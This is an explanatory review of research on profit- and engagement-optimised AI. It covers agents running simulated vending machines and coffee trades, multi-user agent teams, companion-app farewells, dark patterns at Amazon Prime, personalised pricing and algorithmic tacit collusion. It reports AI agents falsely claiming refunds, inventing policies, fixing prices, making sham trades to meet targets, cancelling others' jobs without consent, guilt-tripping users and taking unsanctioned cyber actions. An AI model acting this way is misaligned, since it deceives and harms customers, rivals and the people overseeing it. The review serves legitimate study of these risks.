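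The mental health chatbot Ash is a more encouraging example. Its developer, Slingshot AI, wanted people to return, but Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) first tested several possible rewards on simulated users in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the predicted retention gain of the reward they eventually chose, but it also made the simulated users write less and reveal less about their distress. Rewarding long user messages made the simulated users ruminate.

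The researchers chose a combination of 26 signals, including whether users gained insights, expressed appreciation or complained. Another combination was expected to bring higher retention, but they rejected it because users disclosed less. In a live test with about 6,700 people per group, the new model raised the share of users who came back after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more insight and positive feeling, according to AI judges.

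So a firm can raise retention without obvious harm to users if it looks for harm and will give up some retention to avoid it. But Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's depression improved, and they tested only one of their rewards on real users. They also point out that the same method would work for a company that cared only about engagement.

### Harm outside the conversation

Most of the harm in these studies falls on the audience. The misled shopper, the user with a failed booking and the person whose chatbot endorses a delusion all take part in the exchange, so they have some chance to notice, complain or leave.

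The election results come closer to showing harm to third parties, because if invented statistics swing a vote, the outcome also affects people who never read the statement or who voted the other way. After training with text feedback, Llama gained 4.87 points in win rate, while its rate of invented numbers rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. But El and Zou measured the statements, not what voters came to believe or what happened to anyone afterwards. A disinformation post can also harm people beyond its readers if those readers share it or act on it, but the simulation did not track this.

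The clearest example comes from the therapy setting in Williams and colleagues, where the model learned to encourage users who wanted to steal or commit violence. The victim of a theft is not in the chat, so they can't give the model negative feedback. The users were simulated, so there were no actual victims. None of the live chatbot tests measured losses to people other than the users.

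## How do agents working for one party treat everyone else?

A business can tell a commercial model to make money without training it on the firm's results. Several research groups have tested AI agents this way. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as email and payments. These experiments are weaker evidence about training, because nobody adjusted the model to earn a higher reward. If such an agent cheats a customer, the cause is the instruction combined with what the model had already learned.

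These experiments are stronger evidence about current products, because a ready-made model with instructions is the simplest thing for a business to deploy. Lukas Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that agents already run real businesses, hiring staff and managing supply chains. The experiments also show whether ordinary commercial models already lie or collude when their only goal is profit. Training on results would start from that behaviour and could amplify it.

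### A year of running a vending machine

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to put 20 commercial models in charge of simulated vending machines for a year. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each agent started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and sodas, and had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and answer complaints. Some agents ran alone, while others shared a market with three rivals and could email them. The researchers asked the agents to maximize profit and neither told them to break rules nor forbade it.

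Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and others cited company policies they had made up. The agents also paid for the text they generated, including their own reasoning. In their logs, they go from deciding refunds carefully to dismissing most requests, often without looking at them. This resembles the neglect that the multitask model predicts, since an agent that pays to think saves its thinking for work that raises its balance.

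Three agents formed a price cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It fell apart when one of them found another selling below the agreed price, which it called a "declaration of war". The customers, who had been no party to the agreement, presumably did better once it collapsed. (Whether language models keep prices high without exchanging messages is a separate question.)

### How often, and how deliberately?

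Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate. But Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* that the working paper gives examples but no rates. They counted cases of misconduct in 2,583 emails between competing agents, from 20 runs of the same kind of simulation with 13 models. They used a language model to look for threats, manipulation and attempts to coordinate prices, and a program to compare factual claims with the simulation's records.

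The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and every run contained some. Two judge models from other companies gave figures of 11.5% and 10.4%. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but one model sent only 21 emails, so the ranking is uncertain. The true total could well be higher, because the main judge caught only 57% of the misaligned emails in a check on 50 that one of the researchers had labelled by hand.

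About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and about 21% concerned price coordination. In one of the price coordination emails, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water "to keep margins healthy for everyone", meaning the sellers.

The reasoning logs support Soltes's view much better for collusion than for false statements. Li and colleagues had logs for 218 of the misaligned emails and found explicit intent in 33, most of which involved collusion. The main judge found no explicit intent in any of 131 cases of false claims. The logs are summaries, so they may omit some intent, but many of these claims could be mistakes.

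They were avoidable mistakes, though. The sender could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against its own bank records, and in 73% of cases it had opened those records within the previous simulated day. A rival waiting for a payment that was never sent is just as badly off whether the sender lied or was confused, so counting only deliberate lies would leave out much of the harm.

The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when at least one of the last five emails from the same counterparty had been misaligned. This is a correlation, but it held when Li and colleagues compared each agent with itself. More capable models behaved neither better nor worse.

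### Did newer models behave better?

Andon Labs has run its vending tests on a series of new models, and the results do not improve steadily. Claude Opus 4.6 earned a then-record $8,017.59 in the solo version. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it did so partly by falsely telling a customer it had processed a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its past purchases. The prompt in that version tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, which a model could read as permission to deceive.

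Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 dropped most of this conduct but still fixed prices. The model also earned much less than its predecessors, though much of the shortfall had causes other than honesty. It often left its machine mostly empty, paid suppliers about twice what Opus 4.7 paid, and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers.

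The next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse in some respects. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. In five other runs, where Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 competed directly, only Fable 5 proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

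Fable 5 nevertheless finished last of the three, behind GPT-5.5, so a model can refuse to collude and still do well. GPT-5.5 may even have gained from the others' agreements, since a seller outside a cartel can undercut its members.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 while inventing rival bids to use on suppliers. The model competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy street.

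Sol soon broke the agreement, which hurt its rivals more than its customers. Reece (2026) quotes an account of how Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks and then charged $2.14. Each drink cost Sol $1.50, so it gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take most of its rivals' sales. Buyers paid a cent less than they would have if Sol had kept its word.

A model's statements about ethics don't reliably predict its behavior. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion, but in Li and colleagues' emails it was among the models with appreciable rates of false claims, manipulation and collusion.

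Some of this conduct may depend on the models detecting that the people affected are simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. A model that reasons this way might treat real customers better, or it might mistake them for simulated ones.

### When each person has their own agent

Some conflict is expected between vending machines on the same street because they are rivals. Separate agents can also leave non-rivals worse off, such as people who share an office budget or a restaurant order. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group with a team of agents that each served one user. The team's agents could message each other but had no common goal.

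The experiments used five models and four settings. Researchers shared a budget for AI computing, developers shared a queue for adding code to a project, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or travellers shared an order or booking. There was never enough for everyone to get exactly what they wanted. The table shows the results for two Claude models in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible result.

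| Setting | Model | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Code queue | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The single agent fulfilled this request about twice as often as the teams did.

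Selfishness explains only a small part of this. In the computing setting, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, an urgent patient could be seen in time only if the agent rebooked someone with a routine appointment. Opus 5's agents usually failed by offering the urgent patient a later day, which was too considerate of the other patient at the expense of their own user.

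Messages between agents did not always help. Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded 81% of the time when they could not message each other and about 70% of the time when they could. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases.

Some agents did harm other people's work directly. In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5's never. (A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

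Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The score counted everyone's jobs, but this did not by itself protect any one user, because an agent could raise the score by taking computing time from less important work. The user whose job disappeared overnight might reasonably have wanted to be asked first.

### Do rules and warnings change what agents do?

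Unlike the vending studies, *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested what would happen if the instructions forbade misconduct. It simulated a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, all run by language models. When the agents only had to maximise profit over 90 days, the researchers observed no misconduct. They then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, threatened to replace any that missed it, and let them choose the method.

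OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one of two rival coffee roasters and proposed sham trades to the other. In one run, each sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue, but neither was richer. The two roasters made such trades in all three runs when a second GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, in all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time.

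One extra sentence in the instructions stopped the trades between the two GPT-6 Astra agents. One version warned that an auditor would report such deals, another called them fraud and prohibited them, and each worked in all three runs. Without the trades, average revenue fell from about $34,500 to about $17,300, below the target, and a small profit became a loss of $2,000 to $4,000 because the agents sold real coffee below cost. A business that cares only about the target would have a reason to leave the sentence out.

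Changing the measure was less reliable. With a profit target, sham trades could leave each roaster holding overpriced stock that counted as an asset. Sugiura and colleagues tried writing this stock down at the end of the run. Among the three rivals that had ever accepted sham trades, the trades then fell from six of nine runs to one. But the two GPT-6 Astra agents found another method, which was to stop selling specialty coffee to retailers near the end of the run and sell it to each other at the highest price the new rule allowed.

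Sham revenue mainly deceives the roaster's own board, so it is primarily a failure of direct alignment. The third parties were the retailers who could not get coffee. Sonnet 5.5's refusal doesn't make it socially aligned. It earned the most in the 90-day runs partly by bargaining farmers down to about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7, and Sugiura and colleagues describe its lead as largely a transfer from the farms. A rule against fraud would not prevent this, because it is ordinary hard bargaining.

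Agents may also put profit ahead of much more serious interests. In *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime*, a 2026 experiment, agents faced a scenario about maximising a company's profit, and most of their responses involved suppressing evidence of fraud and violence.

Rules worked best in *Worse Together* when they specified what agents should do at the point of failure. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's. For group orders, a rule against overriding other people's choices or ordering too early helped less, and agents kept overriding choices. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped more. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed cases, 73% succeeded with the block and 46% without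 it.

No profit-seeking agent in these experiments was told that it had a general duty to customers, rivals or the public. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a developer's alignment training may not protect outsiders when explicit rules are missing. In July 2026, two models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cyber test, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted an outside software project. AISI knows of no resulting harm. The conditions were unusual. AISI had disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*, and the tasks had no apparent solution, according to Cyber Daily. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that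 instruction.

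## How do dark patterns and personalised prices turn customers' losses into revenue?

Long before firms trained language models on sales, they optimised their websites in a similar way. In an A/B test, a firm shows two versions of a page to random groups of customers, keeps the one that brings more sign-ups or fewer cancellations, and then tests the next change against it. Over the years, designs that do better on these measures become common and the others disappear.

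Each step can be small. Ten changes in a row that each raise sign-ups by 3% raise them by about 34% in total. A firm can also confuse customers without anyone intending to. A designer might shorten a button's label to make the page tidier, and the new label might do better in tests because fewer people notice that they are subscribing.

The result can be a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if well informed and unhurried. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define the term more narrowly, to cover only designs whose makers knowingly confuse or manipulate users. They presume that dark patterns have spread because firms' A/B tests showed them to be profitable. This is plausible but remains an inference, because the tests are secret.

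### How the customer's loss goes unrecorded

Suppose an online shop has two checkout pages and shows each to 10,000 customers. On the first page, the button is clearly labelled as starting a subscription at $15 a month. On the second, the label mentions only free delivery.

| | Clear page | Vague page |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 500 | 560 |
| People who meant to subscribe | 490 | 480 |
| People who subscribed by mistake | 10 | 80 |
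| Revenue over three months | $22,500 | $25,200 |
| Revenue from mistaken sign-ups | $450 | $3,600 |

The shop's test records total sign-ups and revenue, and both are 12% higher with the vague page. The shop can't tell which subscribers signed up by mistake, because they clicked the same button and pay the same $15 a month as those who wanted the subscription. But all the extra revenue comes from people who didn't want the subscription, since the vague page attracted ten fewer people who did.

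A longer test may not change the result. Suppose the mistaken subscribers notice after three months and leave, while everyone else stays for a year. Over the year, the vague page still earns $90,000 and the clear page $88,650. The clear page would come out ahead only if more than about 43% of the mistaken subscribers got full refunds and the shop subtracted those refunds from the test results.

### What experiments show

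Luguri and Strahilevitz measured the effect of dark patterns on a representative sample of Americans. They told participants that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and varied what people had to do to decline it. Compared with a control group, people who faced mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled, and those who faced aggressive ones were almost four times as likely.

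The aggressive designs caused a strong backlash, but the mild ones did not. This weakens the argument that a firm's concern for its reputation will protect its customers. A firm that measures only sign-ups would choose the aggressive design. A firm that also counts lost goodwill might switch to the mild one, but it would have little reason to give that up too. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild designs, so they are likely to lose more.

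Adding a step can affect people's choices more than changing how a page looks. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie consent requests they saw during their ordinary browsing. In preliminary results, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time even without dark patterns. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while purely visual changes had smaller effects.

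### Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime, a subscription for fast delivery, video and music, shows what can happen when a large firm discovers that its sign-up page misleads people. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, sued Amazon over how it enrolled and kept Prime subscribers. Prime then cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States and brought in $25 billion a year in fees.

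The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes many of Amazon's internal documents, but it gives only one side of the dispute, and many figures are redacted in the public version. According to the complaint, shoppers without Prime had to get past a page advertising it before they could pay. In 2018 that page had a large orange button reading "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", which enrolled them in Prime. The link to decline was less conspicuous, and Amazon's own researchers found that customers missed it and that the price and automatic renewal were not prominent.

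Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad" and used it from 2016 until about April 2023. Joining took one or two clicks, while leaving took at least six on a computer, over four pages with fifteen options, and at least eight on a phone. The button marked "End Membership" opened the first of several pages that offered reminders, other payment plans and chances to stay, instead of ending the membership.

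The FTC says that Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. Cancellations fell by 14% after Iliad's introduction, according to internal documents obtained by Insider and cited in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. This figure doesn't separate people who changed their minds from people who gave up. An internal working group found that some customers left the process early because they wrongly thought they had already cancelled, and they would have counted as prevented cancellations.

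### Why clearer pages kept losing

In 2018 Amazon tested clearer pages in a project called Lucent. It changed the orange button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and the link to "No Thanks", and made the price easier to see. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime department ended the project. The department opposed the changes because Amazon judged it largely by subscriber numbers. A separate design department, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it eliminated, supported them.

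In 2019 the designers took the dispute to a senior executive, who told the Prime department to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon introduced a clearer page across the United States anyway, with a proper "No thanks" button and a visible price. By November Prime was clearly going to miss its financial goals, and in December executives reversed the changes.

An internal Amazon memorandum from 2020 had already pointed out that the company tested each new page against the existing one, so a page that prevented accidental sign-ups appeared to lose members. A firm that tests this way can arrive at a confusing design through a series of small changes that each raise sign-ups, and every attempt to undo it then looks like a failure.

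A/B testing can produce a harmful design without anyone intending it, but it doesn't explain why Amazon kept this one. Company surveys had found people cancelling because they had never meant to join. One employee wrote to a vice-president that an unknown $12.99 charge could be a family's grocery money. The FTC also alleges that another executive defended the situation by saying that people who joined unknowingly would see how good Prime was and stay. Some probably did, so their fees overstate their loss. But Amazon refunded only those who noticed the charges and complained.

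People made these decisions, and the complaint does not describe an AI system trained on sign-ups. Such a system would have had the same incentive to reject the clearer pages, and could have done so without a human decision.

On 17 September 2025 the court ruled on part of the case, finding that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing all of Prime's terms. Later that month, just after the trial began, Amazon settled, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It must also give customers a clear button to decline Prime and make cancelling as easy as joining.

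Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (TheWrap, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*). It also said it had already made the changes the settlement required, some of them years earlier (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025).

The FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people, so the average refund is about $43, or just under three months of Prime fees. The whole settlement equals about a tenth of one year's Prime fees, and it came nine years after Amazon introduced Iliad.

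### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

A chatbot's messages can make it harder for users to leave. Companion apps such as Chai earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising, so they usually benefit when people stay longer.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. About 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app, included a farewell. In long conversations the share could exceed half.

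The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, never used such pressure. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and some companions described physically holding the user back.

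This audit doesn't show why the apps reply this way. Their developers may have instructed them to, training on engagement may have favoured such replies, or the models may have been playing a dramatic character. Irvine and colleagues described in 2023 how Chai had trained its chatbots to keep people talking, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Rewarding engagement therefore doesn't seem to lead reliably to clingy farewells.

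To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with a slightly different neutral farewell, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the average results from both experiments.

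| Companion's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Promising "one more thing" produced about 16 times as many further messages as the neutral farewell. People rated it as more manipulative, but it did not make them more likely to want to quit. Grabbing and begging also prolonged the conversation, but lost much more goodwill. As with the subscription plan, the tactic that caused little anger would be the safest for a firm to keep, and here it was also the most effective.

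People who kept talking were not necessarily enjoying themselves. Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" reply worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and an app that counts messages would record even a reply like "You can't stop me" as engagement.

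These experiments used paid participants who had just started using the companion, and the ratings were of a fictional company. People who have talked to the same companion for months may react more strongly to guilt, which had no measurable effect here. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. An extra 80 seconds is a small loss for most people, but it could matter more to someone trying to cut down.

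### Charging each customer a different price

Some of the cheaper offers on Amazon's cancellation pages were for students and people receiving government assistance. Companies often use discounts like these to charge less to people who might not pay the full price. Personalised pricing applies the idea to individuals. MLex's *US FTC seeking input on enforcement policy on personalized pricing* (2026) defines it as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend.

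The earlier subscription example can show who gains and who loses. Each subscription costs $6 to provide, 120 people value it at amounts spread evenly between $6 and $30, and the most profitable single price is $18. Suppose the firm can tell from its data whether a customer's value is above or below a cut-off, so it can charge two prices. The last row of the table shows the outcome if the firm knew everyone's exact value.

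| Pricing | Buyers | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Profit plus surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $18 | 60 | $720 | $360 | $1,080 |
| Cut-off at $22: people pay $22 or $14 | 80 | $960 | $320 | $1,280 |
| Cut-off at $18: people pay $18 or $12 | 90 | $900 | $450 | $1,350 |
| Everyone pays the most they would | 120 | $1,440 | $0 | $1,440 |

The most profitable cut-off is $22. The 40 people who value the subscription most then pay $4 more than before, while another 20 pay $4 less. A further 20 who didn't buy it before now do so at $14. Buyers as a group lose $40, although total value rises by $200.

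A cut-off at $18 would be better for buyers, because nobody would pay more than under the single price and 30 more people would buy. The firm would also earn $180 more than before. But it would earn another $60 by moving the cut-off to $22, so a pricing system trained on profit would learn to do that.

If the firm knew the most each person would pay and charged them that, everyone who valued the subscription at more than what it costs to provide would get it. That would create the most total value, but all of it would go to the firm. Personalised pricing can help buyers, hurt them, or help some at the expense of others, depending on what the firm knows and how it uses that knowledge.

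Competition can change the effect of personalised prices, because a firm that can identify customers who are about to switch to a rival has a reason to offer them a lower price. Customers who rarely compare prices may then pay the most.

Someone may be willing to pay a lot because they have a high income, but also because they need to reach a funeral tomorrow or have no other shop nearby. Personalised prices therefore don't simply charge rich customers more and poor customers less. Customers may also never find out that they paid more, since each sees only one price.

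Firms can use the same method to set wages. If a firm can predict the lowest payment each driver will accept, it can offer exactly that, and a profit metric will count the driver's loss as a saving.

### The FTC's inquiry

Regulators still know little about how far large companies personalise prices. On 28 October 2026 the FTC announced that it was ordering companies to explain the practice (FTC, 2026). *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists the nine recipients: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The FTC wants to know whether their prices vary from person to person because of loyalty programmes or algorithms that analyse personal data. Companies that use gig workers must also explain how they use such data to set pay. The companies have 45 days to respond, until about 12 December.

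In an earlier study, begun in 2024, the FTC questioned eight firms that allegedly sold pricing tools or advice to other businesses. The agency later closed the study and now says it learned nothing from it about actual pricing decisions. The new orders go directly to companies that may be setting the prices, but receiving one doesn't mean a company has personalised its prices or broken the law.

The FTC has also proposed a policy on disclosure. According to a September letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), a company may be breaking the law under this policy if it fails to clearly disclose that a price depends on customers' personal data when they reasonably expect it not to. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says the agency has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, according to MLex. Disclosure would help customers who can buy elsewhere. The subscription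 example has no rival seller, so the 40 people paying $22 would know why their price was higher but would still have to pay it or go without.

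## Can simple pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without an agreement?

Customers can normally avoid a firm that charges too much by buying from a rival. That protection weakens if both firms use pricing software and the two programs settle on high prices. The vending agents in the Bay Street Triumvirate fixed their prices by email. Economists have studied whether much simpler programs can also arrive at high prices without exchanging messages or being instructed to cooperate. Each firm would then be succeeding by its own profit metric, at the expense of both firms' customers.

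### Why a rival might not undercut

Much of this research uses a simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make, and they set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Most buyers choose the cheaper product, some prefer the dearer one anyway, and some buy neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's sales per potential buyer are

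q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The table shows what happens when both charge the same price.

| Both firms charge | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive price) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| 1.78 | 0.414 | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| 1.925 (monopoly price) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.327 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price gives the two firms the highest combined profit. Any price held above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

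Suppose both firms charge 1.925. If one cuts its price to about 1.66, its profit for that round rises from 0.337 to 0.412, mostly at the other's expense. If the firms competed for only one round, each would have this reason to undercut the other, and high prices could not hold.

Repeated competition changes the calculation because the rival can respond. If the rival reacts to any price cut by charging the competitive price forever, a rule called a grim trigger, the firm that cut its price gains about 0.074 once and then loses about 0.114 in every later round. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. The later losses are therefore worth 0.114 × δ / (1 − δ) today, which exceeds the gain whenever δ is above roughly 0.4. Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0.95, which makes the losses about 30 times the gain.

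The theory of tacit collusion explains how firms can keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to each other's prices, without communicating or agreeing. The theory shows that high prices can last, but not that firms will reach them. Charging the competitive price in every round is also stable, and firms must settle on one of many possible high prices without talking, which people find hard. In early laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, although some later experiments found more of it.

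### Learning prices by trial and error

The programs in this market use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table of long-run profit estimates, with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous round and a column for every price it could charge now. Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so each table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

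In each round, the program finds the row for the current situation and usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, to learn what happens. It then observes its profit and updates the one entry it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how quickly new results replace old ones.

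For example, suppose both firms have been charging 1.78 and one program tries 1.58. Its current estimate for that move is 6.10. It earns 0.355, more than the usual 0.323, but the best estimate in the situation that follows is only 5.80. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.10 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 5.80), or about 6.06. The estimate falls even though the price cut raised profit that round, because it led to a worse situation. A program can learn to avoid undercutting in this way without any concept of a cartel.

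The program tries random prices less often over time. In the main experiment, it chose every price at random at first, and was still choosing about 14% of them at random after 500,000 rounds.

### High prices and a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which experimentation fades, and ran 1,000 simulations of the main one. They measured the result with an index of profit gain:

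profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% if the two firms earn what they would under normal competition and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist. If both charge 1.78, for instance, the index is (0.3230 − 0.2230) / (0.3375 − 0.2230), or 87%. That price is only 68% of the way from the competitive price of 1.473 to the monopoly price of 1.925. The index is higher because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

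Average profit gains ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations. In the main experiment the average was 85%, so each firm earned about 0.320, or 44% more than under competition. At a price of 1.78, buyers lose 0.275 in surplus compared with the competitive price, which is more than the 0.200 the two firms together gain.

To test for retaliation, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one to undercut the other for a single round, and then let both continue as they had learned. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. When the starting price was 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so one round at that price costs the firm that made the cut more than twice what it had gained. In over 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable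 overall.

High prices also largely disappeared when retaliation was impossible or hardly mattered. With the discount factor δ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, the gain was only slightly above the 12% that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list.

The effect weakened with more competitors but did not disappear. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. With two firms, it stayed above 70% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. The gain fell most when a firm entered and left the market at random, but only to a little below 60%.

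### Retaliation or failed learning?

Programs can also charge high prices because they have learned badly. A program that has never properly tested undercutting may keep its price high even when a cut would raise its profit. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists call this "spurious" collusion, as distinct from "genuine" collusion, which depends on reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues thought their price-cut test showed genuine collusion.

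In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the pairs, the other program responded by cutting its price, just as it did after the forced cut. A firm trying to protect high prices would have little reason to do this.

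They traced the recovery to how the pairs behave from any starting point. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually lead back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their simulations, but took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. They also noted that after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before recovering, which a system drifting back to its resting point would not do. This counts against the simplest mechanical explanation, but it doesn't show that the low prices are a response to cheating, since they also follow price rises.

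Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable long-run strategy against each trained program, taking its reactions into account. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best long-run strategy would have earned 17.5% more on average than the programs' own strategies. The programs did not find these better strategies because they had almost stopped experimenting by the time prices settled.

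This is hard to reconcile with the original study, which reported that about half of the pairs in the main experiment were already playing their best responses to each other, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only a single change of price, not a whole new plan. Training also matters. When they trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, although five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

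Customers pay the same price whichever side is right. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy, because a regulator who searches the software for a rule that punishes price cuts may not find one.

### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

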